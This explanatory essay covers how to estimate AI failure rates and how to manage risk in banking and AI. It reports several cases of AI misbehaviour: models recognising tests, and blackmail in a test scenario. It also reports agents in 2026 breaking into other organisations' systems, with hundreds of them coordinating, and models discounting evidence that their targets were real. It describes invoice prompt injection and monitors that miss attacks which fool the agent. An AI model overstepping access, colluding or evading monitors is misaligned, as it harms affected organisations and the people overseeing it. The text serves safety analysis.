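The rule of three and forecasts based on the worst test queries both assume that later inputs come from the same source as the tests. That assumption is more reasonable for driving in Phoenix, where the streets change little from month to month, than for a language model. What people ask of a model changes all the time, partly because they find new uses for it and partly because some of them try to make it misbehave. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the model fail every time, the failure rate for that attacker is 100%, even if the prompt would come up by chance only once in a trillion conversations.

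Developers also replace their models every few months. Strictly speaking, a new version starts again with N = 0. We could carry over some confidence from the old version if we knew the changes couldn't have made the model less reliable, but further training can alter any of the weights. Littlewood and Strigini had the same worry about a single repair to an ordinary program, even though the programmer could see which lines had changed.

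A third difficulty, which hardly arises for cars on public roads, is that language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This may be part of the reason Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't resort to blackmail in the test described earlier.

We can work out how much this weakens a clean record. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Only the tests it fails to recognise then tell us anything, so if it recognises a share r of them, the upper bound rises from 3/N to

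3 / (N × (1 − r))

If a model passes 10,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If it recognised 17% of them, the highest rate that a probe detected in Claude Mythos Preview, the bound would rise only slightly, to 3.6 in 10,000. At 99%, the bound would be 3 in 100. If the model recognised every test, we could learn nothing from the record about its behaviour outside tests.

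An average of 17% may therefore be misleading. Tests for the worst kinds of behaviour often need an elaborate story, as the blackmail test did, and a model may recognise nearly all of these as tests but hardly any of the routine ones. The probe may also miss some cases of recognition, so r is uncertain.

Records from real use largely avoid this problem, but they include only the failures that someone notices. A car crash is obvious, but a subtly wrong answer or a false database entry may not be. If reviewers catch only one failure in ten, a record of N tasks with no reported failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 30/N instead of 3/N.

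### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems or taken unauthorised actions there. Most of these happened during tests or internal work. They show that the failure rate isn't zero, but we can't calculate it without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. IIHS had the same problem with the robotaxi companies that don't publish their mileage.

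The incidents also show that failures can be far from independent. METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents and found that hundreds of them had taken part after communicating with one another. The estimated failure rate depends heavily on whether this counts as one failure or hundreds, and no formula for independent tests can determine which count to use.

In some of Anthropic's incidents, models treated a real situation as a test, which is the reverse of the test-recognition problem. They had been told that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic, they discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. A model that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested is easier to catch in testing, but it is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

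Developers could turn such disclosures into a proper record by publishing the number of tasks alongside the number of incidents, separately for each model version and kind of work. Small unauthorised actions, like injury crashes, may be common enough to measure this way. A fall in their number may not mean that disasters have become less likely too, because nobody has shown that an agent's small transgressions and its most dangerous ones have the same causes. With cars there is some basis for inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries, because the same collision can bruise one person and kill another.

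## How banks, regulators and AI developers manage models they cannot explain

Banks relied on imperfect models long before they had neural networks. Models help them decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. For fifteen years, US banks worked from the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) The guidance assumes that every model has errors, and that even a good one can do damage if people use it for something it wasn't built for. It asks banks for three kinds of check:

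- *Conceptual soundness*: reviewers examine the theory, assumptions, data and mathematics behind the model, and compare it with alternatives.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: the bank checks that the model still works as markets and customers change, and records how often staff override it.
- *Outcomes analysis*: the bank compares the model's forecasts with what happened.

The reviewers should have no stake in the model's approval and enough authority to get it changed.

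A traditional credit score might deduct two points for each missed payment. If a reviewer asks why it deducts two, the developer can point to the repayment data. A neural network's developer can justify its training data and size, but nobody chose the rule it uses to refuse a particular applicant. The other two checks still work, at least in part. The bank can count defaults among the applicants the network approved, though it never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid.

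The 2011 guidance also covers models that a bank can't validate properly. If reviewers find serious faults, the bank should stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until the faults are fixed. If there is too little data to test a model before its first use, the bank should tell everyone who relies on it about this limitation and add other controls.

In April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness, but accepts that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than a review of the theory. This makes it easier to approve a neural network that scores loans. However, a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents, the models that are hardest to explain, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to work out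 its own controls for them. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones and agents.

### Trading explanation for performance

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, examined the same problem. It found that most existing guidelines don't mention explainability but assume it, for example by expecting senior managers to understand the models they approve. Regulators also expect closer scrutiny of riskier models. Because a model that nobody can explain usually counts as riskier, the guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

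Banks and insurers already use methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. An insurer might tell a driver that driving history accounted for 40% of the premium, the type of car for 30% and location for 20%. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such explanations can misdescribe the model, shift drastically after a small change in the input, or mislead while sounding plausible. Many firms also buy their models from companies that won't reveal how the models work. Regulators disagree about how firms should handle these models. US guidance from 2011 let banks rely more on testing, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it.

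Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could sometimes accept a model that falls slightly short of the standard for explanations, if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. The bank would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests, human oversight and *circuit breakers*, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions.

One proposal is to set a strict *output floor* for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Suppose a standard formula requires $100 million and the floor is 80% of that. If the bank's neural network calculates that $50 million is enough, the bank must still hold $80 million. The floor limits the harm an error can do, so the regulator doesn't need to know why the network gave a low figure.

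An essay in Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, goes further and argues that regulators should judge generative AI by its results and by whether people can act on its failures, rather than by its interpretability. This is reasonable for common errors that a bank can count, such as wrong answers to customers, but much less reassuring for failures too rare to have happened yet.

According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2021 OCC booklet called for a judgment on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists the booklet among the documents that regulators withdrew in April 2026.

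### A monitor for AI agents at Barclays

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), two analysts at Barclays, used interpretability to build a monitor intended to catch an agent's mistakes before it acts. The monitor reads a language model's activations just before each step, converts them into sparse autoencoder features and passes these to two probes. One probe estimates whether the step requires a tool, such as a search for a company's latest accounts. The other rates the next use of a tool as low, medium or high risk. A bank could then allow the action, send it to a person for review or block it.

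For GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the first probe was right 75% of the time and the risk probe 90%. But about 89% of the actions were low-risk, so a monitor that rated everything as low-risk would have done almost as well as the risk probe. The results for the 69 high-risk actions, such as logging in to an account or sending a message, are more informative. The risk probe rated 49 of them as high-risk, 3 as medium and 17 as low. It also gave 20 false alarms. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the risk probe correctly identified 61 of 89 high-risk actions.

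Probes on the ordinary activations were more accurate on this data, and Google DeepMind found the same when it compared the two methods for detecting harmful intent. Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoder because it lets an auditor see which features triggered a warning. In Gemma, the strongest features for risk concerned passwords and logging in, which are plausible signs of risk. In GPT-OSS, the top five included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would do little to help an auditor understand a warning.

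Tatsat and Shater also removed the most important features and ran the probe again. In four cases out of ten, removing ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer on whether a tool was needed. They point out that this shows what the monitor relies on, but not what causes the model to act.

*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the monitor as a research setup. Barclays introduced a separate governance system for generative AI across the bank in early 2026. According to *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch*, the system includes 35 controls, and eleven teams help assess each proposed use.

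### Event trees

A monitor that misses three high-risk actions in ten may still be useful if other safeguards back it up. Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how well several imperfect safeguards work together. They break a disaster down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on reactors, in 1975.

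An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard works or fails. A *fault tree* works backward from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a bank's AI agent pays invoices, and criminals send it 1,000 invoices a year with hidden instructions to pay the criminals instead. They get the money only if the agent obeys, the monitor misses it and a human reviewer approves the payment. We don't know the exact probability of any of these steps, so we give each a range.

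| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys the hidden instruction | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Monitor then misses it | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Reviewer then approves the payment | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| All three happen, per attack | 0.0005% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Successful thefts per year | 0.005 | 0.2 | 8 |

The result ranges from one theft in 200 years to eight thefts a year, a factor of 1,600, because multiplying the three estimates also multiplies their uncertainties (100 × 4 × 4). The estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result spans a factor of about 150. That is still too wide for the bank to judge whether it has a problem.

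The calculation also needs the probability that the monitor misses *attacks that fool the agent*. If both are language models, the same trick may work on both. If the monitor missed 90% of these attacks instead of 20%, the middle estimate would rise from 0.2 thefts a year to 0.9, even if the monitor's miss rate across all attacks stayed the same.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current AI risk models assume such quantities are independent, and that the assumption is rarely justified. The number of pairs that might be related also grows quickly, from ten among five quantities to forty-five among ten.

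One remedy is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. We could use one to give the monitor a different failure rate for each kind of attack. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations, and somebody has to supply a probability for each. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent criminals who change their methods after the bank improves its defences.

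An event tree also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with an electricity grid. Engineers can draw the grid's generators, lines and transformers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in a way that isn't on anyone's diagram.

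Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and what it could affect. Assessors then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood, such as one spanning a factor of ten, and record their assumptions. This avoids false precision, but our invoice example would cover more than three such bands.

### Where the probabilities come from

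Jackson and colleagues describe three sources of numbers for these models, all with serious gaps. Tests can show that an AI system is able to do something, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Records of past incidents depend on what people chose to report, and a record of a cyberattack often doesn't mention whether the attackers used AI. Expert judgment, the third source, fills the gaps left by the other two.

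*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using threat reports and past cases, and one expert reviewed the figures. Nine experts then estimated how much AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They did this in a *Delphi study*, in which participants see the group's answers and revise their own. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates for implausible values.

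The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range and calculates the damage. This gives a spread of possible results instead of a single figure. The results depend on the ranges the experts supplied, so the simulation can't correct for anything all nine experts overlooked, however many times it runs.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert judgment as a precedent. But reactor experts can check many of their guesses against decades of records of pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to make informed judgments when they have no data to calibrate them on, as with AI disasters that have never happened.

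These models may be more useful for comparisons than for totals. In the invoice example, halving the reviewer's error rate would halve the number of thefts, however often the agent obeys. The range for the agent is also much wider than the other two, so the bank would learn most by testing the agent.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invoice agent, the main claim might be that it can't send more than $10,000 to an account the bank hasn't approved. Three smaller claims could support it:

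- The payment system blocks such transfers. The evidence is a review of its code and a series of attempted transfers.
- The agent can't change the payment system. The evidence is its list of permissions and the results of attempts to break in.
- If the agent tries anyway, someone finds out in time to stop it. The evidence is the monitor's record in tests.

Laying out the argument this way shows reviewers where to look for mistakes. They would probably concentrate on the second claim, because on several occasions in 2026 AI agents got into systems they weren't supposed to reach. The argument hardly depends on how the network works, since most of the protection comes from the ordinary software around the network.

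A safety case has to rely more on the network itself when the claim is that a model won't *try* to cause harm. The developer would probably cite good behaviour in tests, and a critic could reply that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Interpretability can help assess this objection. In the blackmail test, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse once researchers suppressed the signs that it had recognised the test, which weakened the case for its good behaviour. If its behaviour had not changed, the case would have been somewhat stronger, but the researchers might still have missed other signs of recognition.

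Interpretability can therefore support or undermine one step of the argument. To rest the whole case on interpretability, a developer would have to show that the tools detect every harmful plan a model could form, and nobody has shown this. Wisakanto and colleagues treat analysis of a model's internals as one kind of evidence, alongside tests and experience with similar systems. Jackson and colleagues see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases because, they say, safety cases don't try to cover every risk or calculate its probability.

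According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. It now concentrates on the narrower goals of catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of incidents.

One reason for the change is that reading models' written reasoning may be getting less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Many safety cases would need a way to detect bad intentions, and written reasoning has been the easiest place to look for them.

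### Probability, threshold or explanation?

Anthropic has published a responsible scaling policy, OpenAI a preparedness framework and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework, all for managing severe risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, such frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and call for measures such as tighter security or a pause in deployment when a model reaches one.

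| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' frameworks | Stronger safeguards once a model has a dangerous capability | How likely that capability is to cause harm |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | An estimate and a model of each systemic risk, using "state of the art" methods | Which methods count as state of the art |
| California's SB 53 | An assessment of risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | How likely "plausibly" is |
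| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | How to measure the risk |

AI developers mainly use capability thresholds. These are practical because a developer can test whether a model can help with a cyberattack without knowing how it does so. But the same capability may be harmless in one setting and disastrous in another, depending on who uses the model and how good the defences are. Many thresholds are also vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon, which two assessors could easily interpret differently.

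The EU code comes closest to requiring a probability, since developers who sign it agree to estimate risks as well as test for capabilities. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on how best to estimate them, so two developers could follow the code with different methods and get results that can't be compared. California's numerical thresholds apply to the size of a disaster, not its likelihood.

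A threshold of acceptable probability would be hard to enforce at present. If a regulator allowed at most one successful theft every ten years in the invoice example, the middle estimate of 0.2 a year would exceed the limit, while the low estimate would be a twentieth of the limit. The bank and the regulator could each choose a defensible estimate and disagree about whether the system meets the threshold.

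### Acting without a probability

Suppose an AI agent saves a bank $10 million a year but might cause a single loss of $1 billion. On average, the bank gains if the yearly chance of that loss is below 1%. If the bank knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, it can't tell whether the agent is worth using. Limiting how the agent is used can make the exact probability unimportant.

Now suppose the payment system stops the agent from moving more than $100 million a year, which reduces the savings to $8 million. The bank now gains on average as long as the chance of the loss is below 8%, which is above every value in the range. It can therefore decide to use the agent without learning more about the network. The limit has to be in software that the agent can't change, because otherwise the failure that causes the loss could also remove the limit.

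A safety margin can serve the same purpose, but only if it is large enough to cover the errors we haven't measured. The 2011 guidance mentions extra capital as one such margin, and warns that figures that look cautious may not be. Suppose a bank models its yearly gains and losses as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $10 million. Under that model, losses exceed $23 million only once in 100 years, so the bank prepares for a loss of that size. If the true standard deviation is $30 million, losses will exceed $23 million in more than one year out of five.

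Staged release limits how many people a failure can affect while developers gather evidence of a system's reliability. By the rule of three, a system that has completed 10,000 tasks without a failure should fail at most about three times in another 10,000 similar tasks, but it could fail 300 times in a million. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations at first. Such organisations may use a model very differently from the general public, so a good record with them may not predict how it will perform for everyone else. Staged release is also little use against a failure that must never happen.

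Insurance transfers a loss to an insurer, but the insurer needs to estimate its probability too. If a failure would cost $100 million, a 0.01% chance of it each year means an average yearly loss of $10,000, and a 1% chance means $1 million. An insurer who can't tell which probability is closer may charge for the higher one, cap the payout or exclude AI failures from the policy.

AI failures are harder to insure when many firms use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, usually within a few million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer may not survive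 a $1 billion loss. If it excludes the risk from its policies, the firms or their customers bear the losses, which remain just as likely.

Delay is the simplest response, and it is most useful when people know what they are waiting for. A bank might wait for the results of a test on its own payments, or a developer might wait for a better monitor. Delay won't reduce the uncertainty if nobody is working to gather the missing evidence.

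### Worst cases and lost benefits

Some people would ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. One argument for this rule is that trial and error doesn't work when a disaster can't be undone. Another is that the people who would suffer are often not the ones who profit from the risk. As precedents, Jackson and colleagues point to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable at any probability. A global campaign now calls for similar "red lines" for AI.

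The main objection is that refusing to use a model can also do harm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning complex models could keep banks and insurers from managing their risks better and serving their customers better. If regulators never accept such models for calculating capital, banks also have less reason to develop them. But this argument depends on evidence that the complex model performs better, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a report by Canadian regulators and researchers that questions whether complex models always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. Where they don't, a bank can use the interpretable model without losing accuracy.

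Requiring proof of safety before deployment can delay large benefits, as driverless cars show. If regulators had demanded statistical proof of fewer deaths before allowing Waymo's cars on the road, the cars would still not be approved. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the same distance. But each crash involves only a few people, and regulators could have stopped the cars early if their safety record had been bad. Driverless cars are therefore a poor guide to risks where the first failure could kill thousands.

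Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal that combines the two approaches, with firm guarantees against outcomes society won't accept and probability estimates for everything else. A mathematical proof about a large language model can't provide such a guarantee today, partly because nobody can express "causes no harm" as a formula. A limit outside the network can provide one for some dangers. For example, if a bank's payment system refuses every transfer above $10,000, an AI agent can't make a larger one, whatever its weights contain, provided it can't get around the system.

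Damage is much harder to limit when the danger is information, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, because a single answer may be enough to cause it. Filters and monitors reduce the chance that a user gets such an answer, but they can fail. A developer who considers even a small chance unacceptable would have to withhold the model or train one that lacks the knowledge. Either way, honest researchers who need the same knowledge would also be unable to get it from the model.
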